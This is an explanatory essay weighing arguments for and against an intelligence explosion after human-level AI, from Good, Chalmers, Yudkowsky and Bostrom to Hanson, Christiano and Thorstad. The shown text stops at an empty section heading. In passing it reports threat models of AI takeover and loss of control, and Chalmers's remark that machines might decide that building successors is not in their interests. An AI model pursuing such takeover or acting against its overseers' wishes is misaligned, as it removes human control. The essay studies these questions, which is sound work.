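# Does human-level AI lead to an intelligence explosion? The claim, the evidence and the arguments from urgency

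## The claim and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical burst of progress in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which build better ones still, until AI has gone from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a short time. The idea is more than sixty years old, but for most of that time nobody had a machine to test it on. The leading AI companies now openly aim to automate their own research, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. The paper treats an explosion as a real possibility within a few years. Its twenty-two authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Other researchers think the process would be slow or would stall.

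### Good's argument

The argument got its standard form from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He needed only a few lines to get from there to an explosion. Set out as steps, the reasoning runs like this:

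1. A machine far surpasses any human at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. So this machine can design a better machine than its human designers did.
4. The better machine is also a better designer, so the process repeats.
5. The process goes far and goes fast, and leaves human intelligence well behind.

Step 3 has a small gap. Good compared his machine with any single person, but no single person builds a modern AI system, and the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. A machine that outperforms each of them might still do worse than all of them working together. The usual fix is to run many copies of the machine, which assumes there is enough hardware.

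The larger gap is between steps 4 and 5. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some scale of ability, the successor designs one that scores 5 points higher still, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Or suppose each gain is as large as the last but takes twice as long to find. Ability then rises without limit, but more and more slowly. In both cases, steps 1 to 4 hold without an explosion.

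A machine that can design a better machine leads to an explosion only if each improvement helps the search for the next one by more than the search has become harder. I. J. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite him as someone who thought full automation was enough. They object that it may not be, because ideas can become harder to find and the self-improvement loop can run short of something the machines do not supply. Economists summarize the balance between the help from each improvement and the growing difficulty of the search with one number, the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

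Good's machine also starts out more intelligent than every human, whereas the question today is usually what follows once AI *reaches* human level. Good addressed the step from human level to ultraintelligence when he replied to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had joked that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since people already had an easier way of making human brains. Barrat quotes the reply in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good guessed it was "fairly probable" that if someone could build such a machine at all, they could make it ultraintelligent "at double the cost".

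### Before and after Good

Turing had reached much the same conclusion in 1951, when he wrote that thinking machines would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes the remark and notes that Good had described an intelligence explosion in 1959, six years before the paper that made it famous.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of learning machines, set out a series of milestones for AI in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He expected a general theory of problem solving sometime between 1986 and 2035, and self-improving AI five to ten years after that. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), credits him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth from AI self-improvement, meaning growth whose percentage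 rate rises as the quantity gets larger.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider public under the name "the Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He had little doubt that if people could build a machine equivalent to a human, something more intelligent would follow "shortly thereafter". He imagined that the world would be transformed a month or two after that, or perhaps a day or two.

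The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues trace its popularity, and plausibly its origin, to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008, which extended Good's argument. Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known people warning about AI.

### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that humans can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of humans, across nearly all of that work. Writers use different thresholds for both terms. Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that does so perhaps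 ten times faster. On those definitions, AI has to go from matching an ordinary person to outperforming an entire research field. The gap is much smaller for someone who puts AGI at the level of a top professional and superintelligence just above the best human. Two people who disagree about whether AI will get from AGI to superintelligence in a year may therefore be using different definitions.

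An AI could also be superhuman in more than one way. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs much faster, from a strong kind that thinks better. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might not produce one human insight in a thousand years.

Compute is the hardware and processing that developers use to train AI, run it and test new ideas. Everything else that makes AI better (data, algorithms, code, ways of organising the research) counts as software. Better software can feed back into AI research sooner than better hardware, because a new algorithm can be used almost at once, while a new chip has to be manufactured first, which often takes years. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on what they call a software-driven explosion, which would need no new hardware.

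The automation of AI research means that AI does some or all of the research and engineering that produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research *automatable* once AI, working on its own, can improve AI at least as much as human researchers can at the same cost. Companies might still employ human researchers after that point, because new tools spread slowly or because regulators require it.

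Recursive self-improvement has the least settled meaning of these terms. Some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include computer chips, since engineers use them to design the next chips. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic recently reserved it for a technology that has *fully* automated its own improvement. Here it means something in between, a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. That process can be under way without progress speeding up, since feedback loops are common in technology and most of them do not lead to explosive growth.

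### Two meanings of "explosion"

The term "intelligence explosion" has two current definitions. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

That second definition is coherent, though it may sound like a mistake. If capability doubles every year, it is still finite on any given date. But suppose the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and each later one half as long as the one before. The doubling times then add up to two years, so infinitely many doublings happen within two years. This is the kind of hyperbolic growth Solomonoff discussed, and it is where the mathematical term "singularity" comes from.

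No real machine will reach infinity, because some problems need solving in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The equations stop describing the world long before that point. Economists keep the infinite definition because it clearly marks off a class of models, but as a description of events it can exclude fast change and include slow change. If AI made ten years of progress in one year and then reached a limit, Chan and colleagues would count that as an explosion and Cunningham and colleagues would not. A hyperbolic curve whose first doubling took half a century would meet the infinite definition, even though people alive at the time would notice little change.

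Without a qualifier, "intelligence explosion" will mean years of progress compressed into months. This is the looser of the two senses, and Chan and colleagues admit that it is hard to define precisely, but it describes what people hope for or fear.

Cunningham and colleagues also define a weaker concept, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues regard this as necessary for a software-driven explosion. It is not sufficient, since progress that sped up by a few per cent a year would also meet the definition. In public debate, people often move from evidence of a feedback loop to claims of acceleration and then of an explosion, although each is a much stronger claim than the one before.

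### When, how fast, and what to do

People who argue about an intelligence explosion are often arguing about different questions. One is when AI will reach human level, and a forecast of this is called a *timeline*. Another is how long AI would then take to become superintelligent, which is called *takeoff speed*. A third is what people should do about it.

When human-level AI will arrive and what happens afterward are separate questions. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his error doesn't undermine his five steps, which concern what happens after such a machine exists. Similarly, when AI systems pass a difficult test years ahead of schedule, that is a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but only weak evidence about what happens next. A person can consistently expect AGI in 2028 followed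 by decades of gradual improvement, or AGI in 2070 followed by six months of extremely rapid change. Genewein and colleagues explicitly study progress beyond AGI independently of when AGI arrives.

Takeoff speed and timelines are not fully separate, because something short of AGI may set off an acceleration. Good assumed a machine that is good at everything, but his argument needs only one that is good at designing machines. Chan and colleagues think that AI may well take over AI research before most other work, because the research happens almost entirely on computers and success in it is often easy to measure. Automating it would also give a company a large competitive edge, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. If Chan and colleagues are right, an acceleration could begin while AI still could not do the job of a trial lawyer or a ward nurse. AGI would then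 be a product of the acceleration, and would arrive sooner if the acceleration were fast.

AGI could also arrive without an explosion following. By the DeepMind definition, AGI matches the median human, who cannot improve a frontier AI system. An AGI might be able to do the research but cost more to run than the researchers it replaces. Or it might do the research cheaply, but the missing premise about returns might not hold. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, concedes that machines overtaking people at one skill after another would surpass humans gradually, and that an explosion requires something more.

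Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI systems, from the *broad* ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop might also have an intermediate outcome, in which narrow capabilities improve faster but broad ones stay largely unchanged. AI would then get better at AI research very quickly without becoming a superintelligence.

### The form of an urgency argument

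An urgency argument combines a claim about time with a claim about stakes, and concludes that someone should act soon. Suppose someone argues that a river will top its levee on Thursday night and flood four hundred homes, so the families should leave by Thursday noon. A hydrologist can check the timing and a surveyor can check the number of homes. Even if both claims are right, the advice might be wrong, because sandbags might hold back the water or the only road out might flood first. The recommendation also depends on the belief, often unstated, that this particular action would help and would work better than the alternatives.

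Good opened his 1965 paper with an argument of this kind, that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He didn't say why it had to be built early. Barrat attributes the urgency to the period's nuclear arms race and wars, problems that Good thought only better thinking could solve. Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention humanity need make, but only if it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. People who quote him often leave out this condition.

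In 1998, aged eighty-two, Good took the sentence back. In a third-person biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Vinge also thought that competition would defeat any ban, since a law against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first, so he looked for ways to influence the outcome. Chan and colleagues want governments to act urgently because it may be too late once an explosion starts. They propose monitoring the companies more closely, finding ways to constrain the process, and preparing for its effects.

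All of them take the explosion seriously, but their advice ranges from building the machine early to finding ways to hold it back. Their advice differs because they disagree about whether people could control such a machine and whether rivals could ever agree to wait.

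## The case for a rapid move from human-level AI to superintelligence

Good took for granted that AI would pass human level and that each improvement would help enough with the next to keep the process going. People who expect a rapid transition have tried to justify both assumptions. The older arguments come from philosophy and concern intelligence in general. The newer ones rest on estimates of how many artificial researchers could run on the hardware that AI companies already own.

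### Why AI would not stop at human level

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divided the route to superintelligence into three stages. The first, which he called AI, is at least as intelligent as an average human. The second, AI+, is more intelligent than any human. The third, AI++, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse.

Chalmers argued that whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people make it. Human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to produce greater intelligence. Copying a brain in software, neuron by neuron, has the same drawback, since a more accurate copy isn't more intelligent. Chalmers called a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He thought that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all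 qualify. If one of them produces human-level AI, its developers can keep improving the method to get AI+.

One objection is that human intelligence is near the limit of what is possible, or of what people can build. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound. His argument is a good reason to expect AI+ eventually, but a weaker reason to expect it soon. Machine learning has relied heavily on human-produced examples, and Chan and colleagues note that people may struggle to produce useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

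Chalmers's argument that AI+ would lead to AI++ relies on his "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If each system also runs twice as fast as the last, and the first redesign takes two years, then each later redesign takes half as long as the one before, and all 49 fit into four years.

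Chalmers named diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious way the thesis could fail. He defended it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their design abilities differed relatively little, he thought, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but Turing also had the advantage of working before anyone else had built a computer.

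Chalmers showed that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence, which some people doubt exists. Suppose that only programming ability improves itself, because better programmers build better programmers. Other abilities will also rise if they correlate with programming ability or if a good enough programmer can build systems that have them. For example, an AI that is bad at diplomacy might still build one that is good at it. This partly answers the worry that AI could become very good at AI research and little else, but Chalmers regarded how strongly other abilities are linked to programming as an open question.

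### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Proportionality determines how much each round of improvement adds, but not how long a round takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next round. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

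In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the neutrons that came out at once had been enough by themselves to bring *k* to 1.0006, the same return per round would have doubled the number every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times as fast.

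Yudkowsky asked how much extra thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself. If this return is well below 1, AI research fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, and people have some chance to react. If it is far above 1 and comes quickly, there is an intelligence explosion, which is the outcome Yudkowsky expected. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory gets its return after years, but one that rewrites its own code or rents more computers can use its gains almost immediately to improve itself again.

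Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. If intelligence became drastically harder to improve as it rose, each step from our ape-like ancestors to modern humans should have taken far longer than the one before. He saw no sign of this in the fossil record, even though evolution works by blind trial and error and stayed roughly the same process throughout. An AI that improved itself, by contrast, would get better at making improvements, so its intelligence should rise faster and faster. He also thought intelligence could go well beyond the human level, because human brains evolved for life on the savanna and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

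The fossil record counts against the most pessimistic view, that every small gain in intelligence requires a huge increase in effort. It is much weaker evidence about how hard it is for engineers to increase intelligence. Yudkowsky himself thought the difficulty curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers were almost certainly different.

### Bostrom's two quantities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put effort and difficulty into a single formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

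rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter, defines optimisation power as the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter. The rate of improvement is proportional to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance.

At first, people do all the work of improving the system. As it becomes more capable, it does a growing share, until it does most of the work itself. From then on, optimisation power (the effort going into improving the system) rises with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, it grows even faster. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low at around human level, because a system that had just learned to read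 properly could quickly absorb much of what people have written, and its owners could buy more hardware for it.

A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would probably have used up these easy gains before reaching human level. The objection has held up, since today's language models learned from huge amounts of internet text long before they could do a researcher's job. It doesn't refute Bostrom's other argument, that effort will grow enormously once AI supplies it.

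In one of Bostrom's worked examples, intelligence goes to infinity after 18 months, but he says that the equations are "intended for illustration only" and that recalcitrance would stop being constant near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of his book from the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, quotes these caveats.

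### Counting the artificial researchers

An AI only as good as a human expert would still have advantages that need no new scientific insight. Its owner could copy it as many times as the hardware allowed, whereas a human expert takes decades to raise and train. The copies could work in parallel and around the clock, and on suitable hardware each could think faster than a person. Developers could pass on whatever they taught one copy to all the others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine AI systems that spend the equivalent of a million years learning a branch of mathematics only five years old.

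Chan and colleagues have estimated how many such researchers one company could run. AI systems read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. The division is simple:

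10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> researchers

The estimate is 20 million, whereas leading companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million because the number of tokens in a day's work could be ten times higher or lower.

The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing to run than today's systems. This could easily be wrong, because developers often get better answers by letting a model generate more text before it replies. But even if an expert-level AI needed a thousand times as much computing for a day's work, the company could still run 20,000 of them. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would use all its hardware for running models to run AI researchers. If it kept half of that hardware for paying customers, it would have half as many researchers.

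A more serious objection is that 20 million copies would not be 20 million independent researchers, because copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas and make the same mistakes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, that some important research is hard to split up, and that mediocre researchers, however many, may be unable to replace one genius. Yudkowsky took Garry Kasparov's chess win against The World, a crowd of players who voted on their moves, as a sign that people pool their intelligence badly. He expected machines to do it better.

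Chan and colleagues reply that if there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or they worked a tenth as fast, progress would probably slow dramatically, so a large increase should speed it up. But a company with a tenth of the researchers would drop its least promising projects first, while one with ten times as many would have to find new projects worth doing. Losing researchers could therefore slow progress by more than gaining them would speed it up. The argument makes a substantial speed-up plausible, but it doesn't show that progress would be thousands of times faster.

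The AI workforce would also keep growing. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running AI at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the same budget would buy 100 times as many AI researchers after eight months to two years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much. Part of the fall in price, however, came from cheaper hardware.

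### Why software comes first

Sceptics have often pointed out that AI can't build chip factories quickly. Eth and Davidson (2025) answer them in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by assuming that the amount of hardware stays fixed. All the gains then come from software, which gives the quick return that Yudkowsky described.

Software progress has been fast even with human researchers doing the work. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to run the best systems at a fixed level of accuracy fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months. They also think efficiency gains understate progress, because they leave out things earlier systems couldn't do at all.

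The argument has two parts, which people often treat as one. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, a company can run far more researchers than before, so progress jumps to a higher speed. The speed then keeps rising only if *r*, the returns to research effort, stays above 1. A company could get the jump without the continued acceleration, and would then have several years of rapid progress at best.

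Eth and Davidson think the evidence favours both. If both hold, the first systems able to do all AI research could create far more advanced ones within months on the same hardware. They acknowledge that limited computing for experiments and the months needed to train a new model would slow this down, but they think researchers could plausibly work around these limits. They also point out that companies would keep buying hardware, which makes an explosion more likely than it would be with fixed hardware.

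### The stages of *AI 2027*

The best-known attempt to put dates on this transition is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It begins with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. The coder helps to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose what to work on and interpret the results. The next stage is an AI researcher far better than any human, and the last is superintelligence across all cognitive work. In the scenario, AI goes from the first stage to the last in less than a year.

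Kokotajlo and his co-authors supposed that the superhuman coder would make software progress 5 times as fast as humans could alone, and that this multiplier would rise to 25, 250 and finally 2,000 at later stages. They estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each stage to the next, then shortened the time accordingly. At 25 times the speed, a step that would take people ten years takes about five months.

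Someone can therefore accept that superintelligence is decades of human work away and still expect it within months. But the multipliers are judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. If the speedup is 2.5 times instead of 25, the ten-year step takes four years. The early multipliers matter most, because the later stages arrive quickly only if AI has already sped up the work that leads to them.

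### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could transform the world quickly even if it never improved itself at an accelerating rate. Their argument concerns the growth of all research, not just AI research.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because each unit of hardware can run about 10 times as much AI of a given quality as the year before, and companies have about 2.5 times as much hardware to run it on. AI still contributes little to total research effort. But if it one day contributed as much as all human researchers combined, and these trends continued for another year, the total would be 13 times as large by the end of that year.

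Ten times as much research would produce less than ten times as much progress, because researchers get in each other's way and the easier discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer scale up training when AI matches human research effort, and there is no software feedback loop. AI research effort still grows 5-fold a year, or about 10 million-fold over the decade.

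Much research also depends on things that extra thinking can't supply, such as laboratories and clinical trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising their requirement to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. They argue that a century's worth of progress could come mainly from fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and that AI could design much better experiments in other fields. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if there is no agreement to slow down.

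The weak point in their argument is the allowance for physical work, which they chose because it seemed cautious, not because they had measured it. If experiments set a hard limit on progress, a thousand times more thinking won't remove it. The argument also applies only once AI matches human research effort, which they expect within two decades.

### How fast and how far

People who expect a rapid transition disagree widely about how rapid it would be. Yudkowsky thought that an AI could take years, months, days or even seconds to get from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence. He included seconds because a processor carries out billions of steps in a second, while a neuron needs at least a thousandth of a second to recover after firing. Bostrom thought the takeoff would likely be either "fast" (minutes to days) or "moderate" (months or years). Chalmers was willing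 to say "within years" for each of his later stages but preferred "within decades" to be cautious. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation, if returns to research stay at their estimated level and nothing else slows it.

Part of the disagreement is about what would do the improving. Yudkowsky pictured one system finding better ways to think, and expected this to matter more than speed. Recent arguments mostly rely on many AI workers in a company, training and testing new models much as people do now. Training runs and experiments take time, so this process lasts months even in optimistic versions. Yudkowsky's AI could skip most of those steps, but nobody has shown that a system can improve itself so directly.

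*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, lists the distance to the limits of software among the main factors that determine how far AI would get, along with the initial speed-up and the returns to further research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the limits are a long way off. By one rough measure, a language model needs 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human does by adulthood, and they doubt that the human brain is close to the best possible. But they give only about even odds that a software feedback loop would produce accelerating progress. Yudkowsky expected AI to go on to invent molecular manufacturing and become more powerful than the rest of the world economy.

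Chalmers thought that if an explosion failed to happen, the most likely reason would be that someone did not want it. People might prevent it, or the machines might decide that building their successors was not in their interests.

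## The case for a slower transition, or none

Other writers think an explosion could take decades or fail to happen even if nobody tries to slow or prevent it, but they agree on little else. One expects an economy that doubles in weeks, while others expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did.

### Many small innovations

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, describe the main topic as the likelihood of a hard takeoff, or "foom", in which one AI goes very suddenly from modest to overwhelming ability. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated it again on stage in 2011.

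Yudkowsky pictured a single project that found a few deep insights about thinking, improved its AI in private and overtook everyone else. Hanson compared this to an imaginary company, UberTool, that claims to have a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep them secret, use them only on itself for a while, and then take over one industry after another. Hanson thought investors would be right to laugh, because tools improve through many small changes, made by many firms that buy from and copy one another. He also gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s built tools to help them build better tools. Their work shaped modern computing, but the team never got far ahead of the rest of the industry.

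Hanson thought that minds, too, get their ability mostly from a huge stock of particular knowledge and skills, and that AI developers would do better to trade these than to hoard them. This argument appears as "Shared AI Wins" in the e-book of his debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in relatively few ways, yet humans took over the planet. He also doubted that AIs built on different designs could easily swap parts of their minds.

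The evidence supports Hanson's view that most innovations are small. Genewein and colleagues report that AI algorithms became more efficient over the past decade largely through many incremental changes, and less through breakthroughs. But one company could find thousands of small innovations by itself if it had enough researchers, and automation could supply millions of researchers.

Hanson's argument also allows for very fast change. He pointed out that the world economy had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and he thought another such shift could make it double every month or so. A blogger at Econlib agreed with him that any superintelligence would arrive gradually, with no dramatic advantage for whoever got there first, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. If Hanson is right, no single machine or company ends up in charge, but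 governments would still have very little time to react.

### Continuous but fast

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, who from 2017 to 2021 led OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend, gave a different reason to expect no sudden jump. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world. By the time the incredibly intelligent one arrived, the economy would be growing almost as fast as that AI could make it grow, and its rivals would have almost equal military power.

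Christiano turned this into a testable prediction. He expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Even his "slow" takeoff would therefore be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had. He would be wrong if growth stayed near 3% until the year in which output doubled.

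Yudkowsky again cited chimpanzees as evidence that a slightly worse version of a human apparently builds no technology at all. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to make technology, whereas companies select AI systems for usefulness at every step. That seems right, but usefulness can still jump at the end of a smooth climb in ability. If AI does nine-tenths of the work of AI research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes only ten times as fast. That limit disappears when AI takes over the last tenth.

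Yudkowsky also expected regulation and habit to keep AI out of most of the economy until very late. AI could then become extremely capable while economic output hardly changed, and the slightly less capable versions that came before would give little warning.

A continuous change may also be fast. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, by Tom Davidson, models the kind of takeoff that people used to call slow. According to the blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the model gives about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, and then less than a year to significantly superhuman AI. The post compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point is much lower than the one next to it.

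In September 2026 Christiano joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He thought full automation of AI research could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. Within six months of full automation, he wrote, algorithms could improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

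Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) presented this as news because Christiano had long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff, but his statement is less of a reversal than that suggests. He called the evidence "very uncertain" and said only that the feedback loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of compute. He didn't say that progress would be discontinuous, and he didn't mention his 2018 essay or its test.

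Still, the scenario he now fears fits badly with the 2018 prediction. The world economy is nowhere near the 19% annual growth that a four-year doubling requires. If AI research were fully automated next year and output soared soon afterwards, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. The prediction could still hold if superintelligence arrived and then took years to build the factories and power stations that rapid growth needs, but then the four-year doubling would come after the dangerous period, too late to serve as a warning. So Christiano has not withdrawn his growth forecast, but nobody can now cite him for the view that gradual change leaves plenty of time.

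### Thorstad on the burden of proof

Hanson and Christiano accept that AI could bring extraordinary growth. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks nobody has given good enough reasons to expect it. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. His argument is about what would come next:

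1. The singularity hypothesis says that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level.
2. Growth like that is extraordinary, so the hypothesis needs extraordinary evidence.
3. There are specific reasons to expect growth to slow: ideas get harder to find, single bottlenecks can hold up a whole process, physical resources run short, and intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it.
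4. The leading defences of the hypothesis, by Chalmers and Bostrom, are too weak to outweigh these reasons.
5. So nobody should place much confidence in the hypothesis.

Much of Thorstad's case depends on the word "sustained". World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of the century its growth rate rose too. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026, but the actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Thorstad notes that even ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

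Thorstad cites drug research to show that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He thinks AI researchers would meet the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. But he concedes that this may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He is arguing against growth over many orders of magnitude. An explosion in the looser sense, with years of progress compressed into months, needs far less growth, so much of his argument doesn't apply to it.

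His claim about computing power is more original. Researchers have found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

But whether growth is linear depends on the scale. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the ratio. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially. Researchers have since offered one, the length of tasks that AI can complete, but they disagree about how much it reveals about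 intelligence.

The same problem affects Thorstad's reply to Bostrom, who assumed that a roughly constant research effort doubled the capacity of machines every 18 months. If so, each extra unit of capacity took less effort than the one before, and an AI that supplied its own effort would grow hyperbolically. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. But Bostrom's formula uses the effort per *unit* of improvement, and a late doubling adds millions of times as many transistors as an early one, so the effort per added transistor still fell enormously. For the objection to work, Thorstad also has to show that intelligence rises far more slowly than the transistor count, which he can't do until somebody settles how to measure intelligence.

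Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, defend the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical critics. They separate a weak version from a strong one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They also offer evidence from machine learning that rapid growth is plausible. In their model, doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. A reader worried that copies of one AI would think too much alike.

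The reply was a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher at a leading company that can either copy her or hire more people. The copies start with the same ideas but can retrain and develop new ones, while each round of hiring draws on weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots and lose the disagreements that often move science forward. The model depends on what happens with a million copies, and neither side had evidence about that.

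Other defenders deny that the claim is extraordinary. They point out that growth in the world economy has tended to speed up over thousands of years, so more acceleration would continue an old pattern. This is a fair reply to premise 2, but accelerating population growth also looked like an old pattern in 1960, and it later ended. Thorstad has shown that the older philosophical defences were thin, but not that an explosion is unlikely given the evidence about AI research that people have gathered since.

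### Intelligence and its surroundings

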